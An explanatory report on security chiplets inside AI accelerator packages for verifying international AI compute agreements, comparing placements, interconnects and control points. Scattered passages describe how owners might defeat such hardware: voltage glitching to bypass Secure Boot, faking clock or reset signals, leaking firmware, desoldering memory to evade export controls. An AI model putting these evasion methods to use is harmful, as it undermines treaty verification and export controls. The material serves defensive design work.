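# Security chiplets inside AI accelerator packages for verifying international AI agreements

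## What is a security chiplet, and what would it do for an AI agreement?

A security chiplet, or security die, is a small piece of silicon inside an AI accelerator that reports on the accelerator's use or restricts it. An accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, and developers train their largest models on many thousands of accelerators at once. Each accelerator already contains several pieces of silicon, called dies. One or more large dies do the calculations, and stacks of smaller ones hold the data. The security die would be added to these, and it would be designed separately and possibly made by a different manufacturer. Ramamurthy (2021), in *Chiplet Technology & Heterogeneous Integration*, defines a chiplet as a die designed to operate alongside other chiplets in a package and not normally packaged on its own. No accelerator on sale contains a security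 die of this kind. The proposal comes from researchers who study how rival states could check each other's compliance with limits on AI.

Suppose two such states agree not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Each has data centres on its own territory, full of accelerators that it made at home or bought from the other side's companies. An inspector who walks through one learns little, because the racks look the same whether they are running a permitted job or a forbidden one. Full access to the code and data would settle the matter, but it would also give a rival some of the country's most valuable secrets. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe that a trusted third party could inspect everything and share only the verdict, but that the major powers would find it extremely difficult to agree on one.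 They propose that a device in each accelerator do the third party's job instead.

Draft treaty language already assumes that chip use can be verified. Under Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the parties accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared facilities. The notes to the article describe this as an incentive to join, because a country may keep using its AI chips as long as supervision can verify that the use is safe.

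*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security. The prover owns the hardware and claims to comply, and the verifier checks that claim. In a treaty between two states, each plays both roles. The verifier has to establish that the prover described its declared computations accurately and that those computations obeyed the rules. It also has to rule out undeclared work on known clusters of accelerators, and clusters that the prover never declared. A security die would help most directly with checking declarations and detecting undeclared work in known clusters, because it could sign a record of what an accelerator did and make gaps in that record visible. It would not reveal a warehouse of older accelerators without security dies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect such hidden capacity to be the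 first thing that defeats enforcement as violations require less computation, and better hardware inside declared facilities would not reveal it.

The record would be an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, its state or the work it has done. The device signs with a private key that should never leave it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key made the statement, but not that the statement is true. An owner who extracts the key can sign anything, and if the owner feeds the device false readings, it will sign false reports.

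Every attestation scheme relies on a root of trust, a component that the verifier has to assume behaves correctly. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for one inside the accelerator, with an identity provisioned in hardware, secure key storage and the ability to attest. Current accelerators have some of these features, but the standard notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Under a treaty, physical attacks are the main threat, because the party with a motive to cheat has the hardware in its own building.

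The root of trust needs more or less physical protection depending on who is cheating. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it expects to escape detection, so tamper evidence may be enough against it. Tamper evidence means that any alteration leaves a mark an inspector can find afterwards. Tamper response goes further by making the device erase its keys or disable itself when it detects an intrusion.

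Random sampling makes tamper evidence effective. If an owner has altered 5 per cent of the devices in a large cluster and inspectors examine 60 at random, the chance that they miss every altered device is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. If the owner has altered only one device in a thousand, inspectors need to examine about 3,000 for the same confidence. Both figures assume that an examination always detects an alteration, which is a strong assumption for sealed silicon.

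### Inside an accelerator package

Nvidia's 2026 accelerator, Rubin, for example, looks like a flat, sealed module from the outside. Under the lid, it has two large compute dies, each about as big as current chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) along their edges. Each stack is a vertical pile of memory dies with a very wide data path to the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes HBM as the best available balance of bandwidth, density and energy use for AI work. A logic die at the bottom of each stack, called the base die, handles the data going in and out.

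The compute dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin layer that wires them together with connections far too fine and numerous for a circuit board. Below the interposer is the substrate, a stiffer and coarser layer that brings in power and spreads the connections out to solder balls on the underside. These attach the whole package to a circuit board, where the host processors, network controllers and power regulators have their own packages. Rubin combines side-by-side dies, which engineers call 2.5D integration, with vertically stacked dies, which they call 3D integration.

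Data traffic falls with distance from the compute die. For Nvidia's older H100, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives about 3 terabytes per second to and from HBM, 900 gigabytes per second over the links to neighbouring accelerators, and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection to the wider network. A monitor on the board has much less data to examine than one inside the package, so it can run much slower.

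Very few factories can assemble such a package. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates CoWoS, the packaging process used for frontier accelerators, and Koopmanschap and Barten count only three makers of HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Anyone who wants to add a die, and any state that wants to observe its installation, needs the cooperation of these firms.

### Three places for the security hardware

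The security hardware could be a discrete module outside the package, a separate die inside it, or a block of circuitry on the compute die.

A discrete module is the easiest to audit. Petrie and Aarne's candidates include the network interface controller, which carries an accelerator's traffic to other servers, and a plug-in card that many servers use for management. Two states could agree on the module's design, publish it, oversee its manufacture and take random samples apart without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Baker and colleagues see the same advantage in separate devices, and add that some could be fitted to accelerators already in service. That would matter if someone later found a flaw, because they estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. However, a module's connections run across a circuit board, where the owner can tamper with them. The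 owner might disconnect the module from the accelerator or send it false signals. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for the management card, which is not on the main data path.

Signals that stay within a die are much harder to alter. An attacker would probably need a focused ion beam, an instrument that cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale. A security block on the compute die also comes from the same manufacturing mask as the rest of the die, so nobody can divert accelerators from the factory before the security part goes in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Petrie to scatter some 10,000 security blocks across the compute die, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and able to shut off essential logic. Together they would add less than 1 per cent to the area of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

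A foreign auditor, however, would have to know what surrounds each block, because a hidden connection elsewhere on the die could switch the block off or give it false data even if the block matched its published design. Accelerator companies keep the rest of the die's design secret, and Petrie and Aarne accept that deep integration would make external audits challenging. They suggest confining the security logic to dedicated blocks that the maker could open-source. An auditor could then study those blocks, but not the billions of transistors next to them.

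Auditability conflicts with resistance to bypass because both depend on how the security hardware connects to the accelerator. Auditors want few, well-documented connections so that they can understand one side without having to understand the other. But such connections are easier for attackers to cut or imitate than thousands of obscure ones.

A security die in the package would move this boundary but not remove it. Auditors could have the die's complete design and could examine samples before assembly. After assembly, its connections would run through the interposer beneath other silicon, where a probe cannot easily reach them. Yet all the die's information about the computation would still come from dies that the verifier has not audited, and a finished package is harder to open and check than a module in a slot. This intermediate option has received little attention in proposals for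 AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that four include both on-chip and off-chip verification, as separate categories.

### The flexHEG proposal

The idea of a separate, auditable processor beside the AI chip goes back to David Dalrymple, known as davidad, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a design called flexHEG. Its two main parts are a secure enclosure and an auxiliary processor. The enclosure protects the AI chip, its memory and the auxiliary processor from tampering. The auxiliary processor, called the guarantee processor in later versions, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, reads the data and instructions passing in either direction, and encrypts what leaves.

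For example, an agreement might limit the number of operations used to train a model. Guarantee processors in many accelerators would each keep a verified record of their own accelerator's operations and share it with the others over authenticated channels. They could then use the combined total to produce a signed statement that training the model took fewer than a given number of operations. The exact number, the model's architecture and its data would stay private.

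The name includes "flexible" because the parties could change the rules through firmware updates. Each update would need signatures from a quorum of authorised parties, and a processor might block its accelerator if it went about three months without an update. An owner could reasonably fear that each update would be stricter than the last. To address this, the 2024 design includes a permanently approved baseline, perhaps only a cap on cluster size, that any owner could return to. It also forbids the device from sending out information without the owner's permission and review. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the proposal, Dalrymple (2025) also treats the absence of covert surveillance channels as a requirement.

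In an April 2025 technical study, Petrie and Aarne broke the design down into 25 requirements, including readiness for large-scale deployment by 2027. They suggested, as a rough guide, that an acceptable cost increase would be 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation demanded it and 20 per cent with high-level political backing. They wrote that the guarantee processor could be a standalone chiplet or part of another die, and listed a "guarantee chiplet" among seven high-level options. Petrie placed such a chiplet beneath the HBM in a 2025 workshop paper, *Guaranteeable Memory*.

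A chiplet supplies only the processor half of flexHEG. The enclosure is a separate problem, and it could surround anything from a single chip to a rack of servers. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably compromise the best enclosures available now, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Ansari notes that concentrating the security functions in one guarantee processor makes them easier to harden physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but also creates a single point of failure.

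Nobody has publicly demonstrated a security die built to verify AI agreements. The closest work is on prototypes made from ordinary components. The flexHEG group reported in 2024 that a proof of concept was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, though it was not meant to satisfy the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that relies on high-resolution power measurements. Chip-security researchers have been working on roots of trust inside packages for the more general purpose of protecting systems assembled from chiplets, as in *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026). In governance research, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature.

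### Verifying past use and enforcing future limits

Parties to an agreement could use a security chiplet to verify what accelerators have done or to prevent them from doing certain things. Prevention requires far more from the hardware.

For verification, the die has to observe, keep an accurate record and protect its key. If the record shows a violation or has a gap, governments decide how to respond. In nuclear safeguards, as Baker and colleagues note, the International Atomic Energy Agency likewise verifies compliance and leaves punishment to states. Petrie and Aarne model the owner as a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to escape detection, because verification would be pointless against a state willing to cheat openly. Such an owner may still assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the hardware. It may also have helped to design that hardware, perhaps steering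 the enclosure towards a form that a particular laser attack can penetrate. But it must tamper with a large number of devices without leaving a trace, while inspectors take random samples and foreign intelligence services look for leaks. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient in these conditions.

Enforcement means that the accelerator will not run a forbidden job, or stops when a licence expires. Here the owner may be a state that renounces the treaty and openly starts dismantling its devices. Inspections no longer deter such a state, and it can assign thousands of experts to find a method that works, then use it on one accelerator after another. The protection must therefore permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker can disable the protection. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would discharge a destructive voltage into the chip, and microscopic one-time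 switches that would leave it inoperable, with a battery to keep the sensors running while the power is off.

To enforce a rule, the die would also need enough control over the accelerator's operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this control, which it calls an "accelerator interlock", among the requirements for flexHEG. A die used only for verification could monitor the accelerator passively. For example, software that runs in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that give signed evidence of the code loaded into them, can already document a training run, but it cannot stop a developer from running the next one without it.

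Enforcement has an advantage over verification because a tamper-proof accelerator that blocks forbidden work cannot do that work even in a hidden data centre. This partly addresses the problem of undeclared clusters, at least for accelerators made after the change. Petrie and colleagues add that enforcement could restrain actors whom the threat of punishment does not deter.

Security chiplets would make each state's AI industry depend on hardware that could shut it down. Petrie and Aarne warn that a participant might plant a backdoor for sabotage, either to stop accelerators or to introduce subtle errors, as the Stuxnet malware did with Iranian centrifuges. The 2025 flexHEG overview proposes keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They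 also describe a compromise in which a known set of the prover's own chips issues the licences, and the verifier can watch those chips' communications but cannot block a licence.

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than impossible. A practical reason to accept that standard for a limit on large training runs is that a state trying to escape a licensing rule may have to defeat thousands or millions of devices and keep enough of them working to form a useful cluster. A spy who wants a model's weights may need to defeat only one device.

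## Where in an accelerator package could a security die sit?

A security die can record or block only the signals that reach it. Its position in the package determines which signals those are, how hard the die is to remove, how much heat it must tolerate, and how many good accelerators its installation would ruin. Designers could mount it beside the compute die on the interposer, build it into the base of a memory stack, spread its circuits through the interposer, or bond it directly to the compute die.

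Manufacturers join dies in two main ways, with microbumps or by hybrid bonding. Microbumps are tiny copper pillars with solder caps. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* gives their traditional pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring bumps, as about 40 micrometres, and SK Hynix now uses 30 in its memory stacks. Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes two dies flat, places them face to face and heats them until the copper pads swell into contact and join. TSMC has reached a pitch of 6 micrometres and plans 4.5 by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). Halving the pitch quadruples the number of connections in a given area. A 40-micrometre grid has 625 connections per square millimetre and a 6-micrometre grid has nearly 28,000, though many of them carry power rather than data.

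### UCIe, the open standard for links between dies

Dies from different companies can exchange data only if they use the same electrical signals and message formats. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for such links. It could let two governments examine one published link design and then use it with accelerators from several companies. The membership list in the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024) includes firms from both sides of a likely agreement, among them Nvidia, AMD and Google as well as Alibaba and the Chinese memory maker ChangXin.

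The standard has three variants. UCIe-S runs over the ordinary package substrate. UCIe-A needs the finer wiring of an interposer or a silicon bridge, and UCIe-3D connects stacked dies. Rea and Choudhary (2025), in *UCIe 3.0 Specification*, give these figures, of which the bandwidth and energy values are design targets rather than measurements:

| Variant | Connection pitch | Reach | Bandwidth | Energy per bit |
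|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCIe-S (standard) | 100–130 µm | under 25 mm | 28–370 GB/s per mm of die edge | 0.5–0.75 pJ |
| UCIe-A (advanced) | 25–55 µm | under 2 mm | 165–2,634 GB/s per mm of die edge | 0.25–0.5 pJ |
| UCIe-3D | under 10 µm, or up to 25 µm at lower performance | direct vertical contact | 4,000–300,000 GB/s per mm² of die area | 0.05 pJ or less |

A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule. At 1 picojoule per bit, moving a terabyte every second takes 8 watts.

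Each UCIe link has three layers. The protocol layer arranges the data into messages, often in the PCIe format that servers already use to connect processors and accelerators. Below it, the die-to-die adapter checks for transmission errors and requests another copy of any corrupted data. The physical layer sends signals over the wires, calibrates their timing and works around faulty wires. A diagram from the UCIe Consortium also includes a raw mode, which lets a designer bypass the adapter and send data in a private format. Two dies that both use UCIe wiring may therefore be unable to interpret each other's messages.

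A slower channel, the sideband, carries management traffic alongside the main data wires. UCIe 2.0 gave each chiplet a management hub through which other components can reach the chiplet's test, debugging and telemetry circuits. It also added a common protocol for management traffic. Electronic Design's *UCIe 3.0* describes this protocol as a link between the management units in a package.

UCIe 3.0 added a "director" chiplet that starts the management network and loads firmware into the other chiplets. With UCIe-S, the director's sideband wires can be up to 100 millimetres long, so it can connect directly to every chiplet without sitting next to any of them. Urgent messages take at most 60 nanoseconds to send. The chiplets can also share an emergency shutdown wire, which any of them can use to request a power cut when it overheats. A security die could take over the director's role and use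 these channels to collect readings or stop the accelerator, but the readings would still come from the unaudited compute die.

UCIe 2.0 defined access control but no other security features. The current version is UCIe 4.0, released on 12 November 2026 (Wong 2026, *UCIe 4.0 Standardizes Memory Connectivity*). The press release in TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration* lists two additions that a security die would need: a spoof-resistant way for chiplets to report their state, and management channels that detect unauthorised changes to messages. Chips usually take three or four years to design, according to the hardware site ServeTheHome, so accelerators with these features are unlikely before late 2029.

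Few AI accelerators use UCIe. The clearest example is Rebel100, from the South Korean company Rebellions. ServeTheHome's *Rebellions REBEL-Quad UCIe and 144GB HBM3E Accelerator at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) describes its package, which has four compute dies and four memory stacks. Rebellions reports that the links carry 1 terabyte per second per channel with a delay of 11 nanoseconds. However, Rebellions' *Peta-Scale SoC for Massive AI Serving* (2026) describes the protocol as a custom one based on UCIe-A. Nvidia joined the two compute dies of its Blackwell accelerators with its own NV-HBI link, and AMD uses its own Infinity Fabric. AMD plans to offer UCIe 1.1 in late 2027, but ServerNews' *FPGA AMD Versal RF получат поддержку UCIe 1.1* (2026) reports this for programmable radio chips, not AI accelerators. A security die with a UCIe port could not connect to most of the world's accelerators unless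 their makers added a matching port.

### Beside the compute die on the interposer

The simplest option is to place the security die on the interposer near the compute die. The packaging company would test the security die and attach it with microbumps, as it already does with HBM, so this requires no new manufacturing process.

Space along the edge of the compute die is scarcer than space on the interposer. SemiAnalysis explains that memory stacks can occupy only two edges, because the other two carry connections out of the package. Packages are still growing. Mujtaba (2026), in *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits*, reports that Intel's newest packaging can hold groups of dies more than ten times as large as the area chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure. A small security die that needs only a narrow link should therefore fit.

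A security die placed to one side of the compute die would receive only the signals that designers route to it. The wires between the compute die and its memory run straight across a gap of less than a tenth of a millimetre, so they would bypass the security die. Designers could instead put it between the compute die and the connections that leave the package, so that all traffic to other accelerators would have to pass through it.

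Sending the memory traffic through the security die as well would use a lot of power. The start-up d-Matrix estimates that packages with the latest memory, HBM4, can reach about 20 terabytes per second (ServeTheHome, *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). At that rate, one extra hop over UCIe-A, at 0.5 picojoules per bit, would use 80 watts, not counting the power needed to examine the traffic. A die that only collected counter values and power readings would need almost none of that bandwidth.

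A slow link may also be easier to audit. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz et al., 2026) describes Occamy, a research processor with two compute dies and two memory stacks on a passive interposer, whose logic design the team has published. Occamy's link between dies is fully digital and carries 64 gigabits per second at 1.6 picojoules per bit, several times the UCIe-A energy target. The group's next link is 16 times faster but needs specialised signalling circuits. Scheffler and colleagues call such circuits the biggest hurdle to fully open chiplets, because their design depends closely on a factory's confidential manufacturing details. States that wanted to publish every part of a security die could avoid much of this problem by accepting a link like Occamy's, which would be more than fast enough for a log of events.

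A small security die beside the compute die has its own path to the cooler, so heat is a minor difficulty, but its power supply needs more care. The Rebel100 accelerator is rated at 600 watts, but Tom's Hardware reports that its power draw briefly doubles when many cores start together, which makes the supply voltage dip. A security die on the same supply could malfunction or record false readings, so it would need its own regulator.

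Testing the die before attaching it would prevent most yield losses, but a bad attachment could still waste the expensive silicon around it. If adding the die ruined 1 per cent of packages, that alone would make accelerators cost about 1 per cent more, at least half the increase that Petrie and Aarne considered acceptable in ordinary circumstances.

### In or under the base of a memory stack

To build an HBM stack, the memory maker etches vertical channels through each memory die, fills them with copper, grinds the die to a thickness of 30 to 50 micrometres and joins up to 16 dies on top of a base die. In the HBM4 standard, the base die has 2,048 data connections and carries about 2 terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis reports 3.3 terabytes per second for Samsung's version. d-Matrix puts HBM's energy use at 2.4 picojoules per bit.

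Security circuits in a memory stack's base die would be on the path of all the stack's traffic without adding a hop. They would not receive data that stayed inside the compute die or went directly to other accelerators. An accelerator with eight stacks would also need eight such base dies, and something would have to combine their records because each would handle only part of the memory traffic.

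This position has become practical because manufacturers build HBM4 base dies with logic processes, the kind used for processors. Such a die has room for encryption, counters and key storage. Up to HBM3E, the previous generation, makers generally built base dies with the same process as the memory dies, which suits dense storage cells better than fast logic. Samsung makes its own HBM4 base dies with a 4-nanometre process. TSMC offers base dies in its 12-nanometre and 3-nanometre families, and SK Hynix announced in 2024 that it would use TSMC for HBM4.

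Some customers want base dies built to their own specifications. SemiAnalysis lists Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI among the companies with custom HBM projects, and discusses moving the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, off the compute die. *HBM der Zukunft* (Rißka, 2026) reports that in August 2026 all three memory makers presented plans for more capable base dies. According to *Hot Chips 2026* (Schilling, 2026), Samsung regards the base die as a central part of HBM's further development.

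Custom designs could help or hurt verification, depending on who designs them. A memory maker could build a publicly specified security block into every stack it sells, and the same stack could serve accelerators from different companies because HBM's interface is an industry standard. But if Nvidia designed the base die for its own accelerators, the security hardware would come from the company whose compute die the verifier cannot audit, so it would not be independent even though it sits on a separate die. UCIe 4.0's new link between compute dies and memory logic dies might preserve a published interface between them if accelerator companies adopt it.

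An agreement that included China would also have to cover Chinese memory. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that ChangXin was preparing to mass-produce an older generation of HBM and that Huawei affiliates were making small quantities. Security circuits designed with SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would not appear in those stacks.

Petrie proposes a separate die beneath the HBM, which would keep the security design apart from the base die. However, the stack has to fit within 775 micrometres, the thickness of the processor wafer beside it. Silicon Almanac calculates that a stack with 12 memory dies has about 60 micrometres for each layer, so an extra die would take up the space of roughly one layer of memory. Every data and power connection would also have to pass through the extra die's silicon.

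The additional joint would reduce yield slightly. If each joint succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a stack with 12 joints works 89 per cent of the time, and one with 13 works 88 per cent. Real losses grow faster because small misalignments accumulate. The maker can test the memory stack before anyone mounts it beside a compute die, so a failure would usually waste only the stack.

Heat is a bigger concern, because it has to escape upwards through the memory. According to the d-Matrix figures, memory cells need refreshing every 32 milliseconds at 85 degrees Celsius, but every 4 milliseconds at 105 degrees. SemiAnalysis reports that HBM faults are already the most common cause of GPU failures in large data centres. If encryption or checking used another 0.5 picojoules per bit, a stack running at full speed would produce about 8 more watts of heat.

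### In an active interposer

The security circuits could be built into the interposer, the layer that connects the other dies. An ordinary interposer holds only wires, but an active one also has transistors. *2.5D Root of Trust* describes such a design for packages whose chiplets come from untrusted suppliers. Each die sends its messages into a network inside the interposer. At every entry point, a monitor checks the sender and the memory address against a list of permissions and drops any message that the list does not allow. One die cannot impersonate another, because circuits in the interposer identify the sender.

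*2.5D Root of Trust* favours an active interposer over a separate security chiplet. A separate chiplet receives only the traffic that the network delivers to it, so a malicious die or a malicious circuit in the network could send messages around it. An active interposer can also be made in an older factory with 65- or 90-nanometre equipment, which many more countries could build or supervise than a factory for modern compute dies.

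The published figures are encouraging but come from a processor with 64 general-purpose cores. Circuits filled 2.68 per cent of the interposer, which limits the chance that a manufacturing defect would hit a circuit. The checks slowed standard benchmark programs by about 4 per cent on average. Total power was 3.2 per cent lower than in an unprotected design on a passive interposer, partly because the active interposer also took over voltage regulation.

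Monitoring an AI accelerator's memory traffic would be much more demanding. One HBM4 stack transfers about 16,000 bits every nanosecond, and an accelerator may have eight stacks. A plausible speed for a monitor made with old technology is one gigahertz, at which it would have to examine 16,000 bits per stack in each cycle. It could instead inspect only commands and addresses, which make up a small part of the traffic. It would then produce only modest heat, but that heat would have to escape through the much hotter compute die above.

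Packaging trends are a further obstacle, because interposers for large accelerators no longer have to be continuous silicon. SemiAnalysis notes that they can be organic, and organic material cannot hold transistors. Intel's EMIB packaging uses only small silicon bridges where dies meet. Active silicon under processors does exist commercially. ComputerBase's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that Intel's Diamond Rapids server processor has 16 compute dies on four larger dies that hold cache memory. This shows that such an assembly is feasible, but Intel designs both layers and makes the lower one with an advanced process, so it does not show that an independent party could supply the lower layer.

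### Bonded above or below the compute die

Hybrid bonding would put the security die in direct contact with the compute die. AMD has sold processors with hybrid-bonded cache dies for several years, and Tom's Hardware reports that Intel began shipping its first hybrid-bonded server processor in early 2026. Based on TSMC's figures, hybrid bonding can carry about 14,000 signals per square millimetre between dies that meet face to face, but only about 1,500 when the connections pass through the silicon of one die.

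The bonding method determines whether a small security die can go on a larger compute die. Joining two whole wafers before cutting them gives the finest pitch, but dies on both wafers must be the same size, and a defective die ruins the good one opposite it. Cutting one wafer first, testing its dies and placing them individually on the other wafer is slower, but it allows a small die from an older process to go on a large compute die from a newer one.

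A security die on top could receive signals from inside the compute die that never reach its edge, such as the activity of individual arithmetic units, but the compute die's designer would have to route each signal to a bonding pad. Memory and network traffic would not pass through a die on top. A die underneath would carry everything that entered or left the compute die, including hundreds of watts of power, and would need to be about as large as the compute die to support it.

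A security die on top would lie between the hottest silicon in the package and its cooler. The d-Matrix design places logic above a memory die and limits power to 0.5 watts per square millimetre, with liquid cooling, to keep the memory below 100 degrees. Nvidia's H100 can draw 700 watts, including power for its memory. Divided by the 814 square millimetres of its compute die, that is about 0.86 watts per square millimetre. A security die made of ordinary logic would tolerate more heat than memory, so this limit would not rule it out, but the cooling would need a new design.

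Low energy use is the strongest technical argument for stacking. The UCIe-3D target is less than 0.05 picojoules per bit. The d-Matrix accelerator uses 0.3 to 0.4 picojoules per bit, about a tenth of HBM's total, with dies connected face to face at a pitch of 36 micrometres rather than by hybrid bonds. The strongest argument against stacking is that a failed bond can waste a finished compute die. Because discarding bonded dies is uneconomical, the d-Matrix memory die includes 72 spare banks out of 840. A security die would need similar spare circuits.

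### Separation, inspection and reuse

Closer bonding makes dies harder to separate. Soldered dies can be removed by melting the solder, and SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that buyers in China were desoldering HBM from GPU packages to get around export controls. Hybrid-bonded dies have no solder between them and would have to be pried apart, which would probably destroy one or both. An inspector therefore could not lift a hybrid-bonded die to examine its face and then put it back.

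The strength of the bond matters less if the accelerator cannot work without the security die. Removing an HBM base die disconnects the memory above it, and removing the interposer cuts every connection between dies, so in both cases the owner would have to build a convincing replacement. A die at the side would have the same protection if all external traffic had to pass through it, but not if it only monitored that traffic. A die hybrid-bonded on top might be very hard to remove, but if the accelerator could work without it, the owner could try to disable it in place.

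Reuse matters because auditors would have to repeat their work for every new design. A die with a standard port could serve several generations of accelerators, and a standard HBM base die could serve several companies. But an active interposer has to match the layout of one package, and a hybrid-bonded die has to match the pads of one compute die to within a few micrometres. UCIe-3D standardises some of this, but Rea and Choudhary describe its aim as constrained interoperability between dies with matching pitches, rather than free substitution.

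The expected trade-off holds at both ends of the range but not in the middle, where a standard HBM base die sits on an essential path and has a published interface, yet doesn't need hybrid bonds. This advantage would disappear if accelerator companies designed their own base dies. The interposer position would be cheaper and easier to audit for a security die that only had to log activity or control external links. Hybrid bonding would be justified mainly if verification depended on signals that never leave the compute die.

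| Position | Connection pitch | Bandwidth and energy | Signals that pass through it | Heat and yield | Inspection and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the compute die | 30–40 µm microbumps | Up to 2.6 TB/s per mm of edge; 0.25–0.5 pJ per bit (UCIe-A targets) | Only those routed to it; external traffic if placed in its path | Own path to the cooler; a bad attachment can waste the package | Easiest to inspect; reusable with a standard port |
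| In or under an HBM base | About 30 µm microbumps in SK Hynix's stacks | 2–3.3 TB/s per stack; about 2.4 pJ per bit | All traffic to and from that stack | Warms the memory above; a failure usually costs one stack | Reusable if the interface stays standard; less independent if custom |
| In an active interposer | Microbumps to the dies above | No accelerator figures; 4% slowdown in a 64-core processor design | Potentially all traffic between dies | Heat leaves through the compute die; sparse circuits protect yield | Suits older, easier-to-supervise factories; tied to one package layout |
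| Hybrid-bonded to the compute die | 6 µm | 4 TB/s per mm² and under 0.05 pJ per bit at 9 µm (UCIe-3D targets) | Above: internal signals brought to pads; below: everything entering or leaving | In the path of heat or power; a failed bond can waste the compute die | Hardest to inspect; tied to one compute die |

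## What could the die observe or block?

A security die is harder to bypass if it sits on a path that the accelerator needs. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. In their design, data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through the interlock, so it can inspect all of them and block any of them. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the proposal, gives the example of a checkpoint for executable instructions.

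An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. Its designers need to know the format of the traffic but not how the compute die works, so the design is easier to move to a new accelerator and fewer trade secrets have to be shared. Amazon already uses a similar arrangement in its Nitro servers, where a network card separates customers' virtual machines from one another. But Amazon owns those servers and wants the separation to work, whereas the owner of an accelerator covered by a treaty may want to defeat the interlock.

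The main drawback of an interlock is that it has to keep up with the path it guards. A faster accelerator may therefore need a new interlock, while a passive sensor could stay as it is. To reduce this burden, Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the security processor access to a buffer on the path and control of the encryption circuits, and leaving the rest of the high-speed logic to the accelerator's engineers.

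A die inside the package could use five control points:

| Control point | What the die learns | What it can stop | Can the accelerator run without the die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-up, reset and clock | When the accelerator ran | All work | Yes, if the owner can supply substitute signals |
| Firmware or keys at boot | Which firmware started, and when | The next start | Until it restarts, or indefinitely if the owner has the firmware |
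| Memory path | Model weights, other stored data and instructions | Use of that memory | Not for large models, if the die carries the traffic |
| Links between compute dies | Data that the dies exchange | Joint work by the dies | Possibly, with each compute die working alone |
| Traffic leaving the package | Which accelerators exchange data, and how much | Membership of a cluster | Yes, but only in isolation |

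### Power-up, reset and clock

An accelerator starts work only when its reset signal clears, and it derives its internal timing from a reference clock, a steady external pulse. A security die that supplied either signal could prevent the accelerator from starting or halt it at any time. The signals carry almost no data, so the die could be small, slow and easy to audit.

The die would also gather very little information. Running time multiplied by top speed gives an upper limit on the work done. For example, an accelerator capable of 10^15 operations per second can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^19 operations in a day. But the limit is the same whether the accelerator spent the day training a model or answering customers' questions. Counting pulses of the reference clock adds little, because the compute die multiplies the reference frequency internally and can change the multiplier.

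A die that controlled the power supply could also certify that an accelerator had been switched off for long enough to clear its memory. Petrie and Aarne's method for counting the operations in a training run begins with this step, because otherwise the results of earlier work could stay in memory while the new count started from zero.

This control point is weak against an owner who can reach the wiring, because only a few wires matter and a cheap signal generator can imitate their signals. The wires are much harder to reach inside a package, but the control still works only if the compute die depends on those signals, and a designer could give the die its own hidden clock.

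### Firmware and keys at boot

When an accelerator starts, it loads firmware, the low-level code that runs its basic functions. The security die could store the encrypted firmware or the key that decrypts it, and release either one only if the owner has a current licence and the tamper sensors detect no intrusion. It could also record a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.

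Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtains the decrypted firmware once could unlock every accelerator that uses it, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The die could instead withhold calibration values that differ between accelerators, but an attacker who learned the calibration procedure could work them out.

The compute die's own safeguards may not stop an attacker from loading stolen or altered firmware. Many chips use Secure Boot, which accepts only code with the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which the attacker briefly disturbs the supply voltage as the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers can make this attack harder by repeating the check and comparing the results.

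After releasing the firmware, the die cannot control the accelerator until the next restart. The firmware could require a new licence every few weeks, and Petrie and Aarne think an update might make this possible on existing accelerators. But the code that stops work when a licence expires would run on the compute die, which the verifier has not audited. Boot control is therefore better suited to recording which software started than to preventing a determined state from using its accelerators.

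### Guaranteeable Memory

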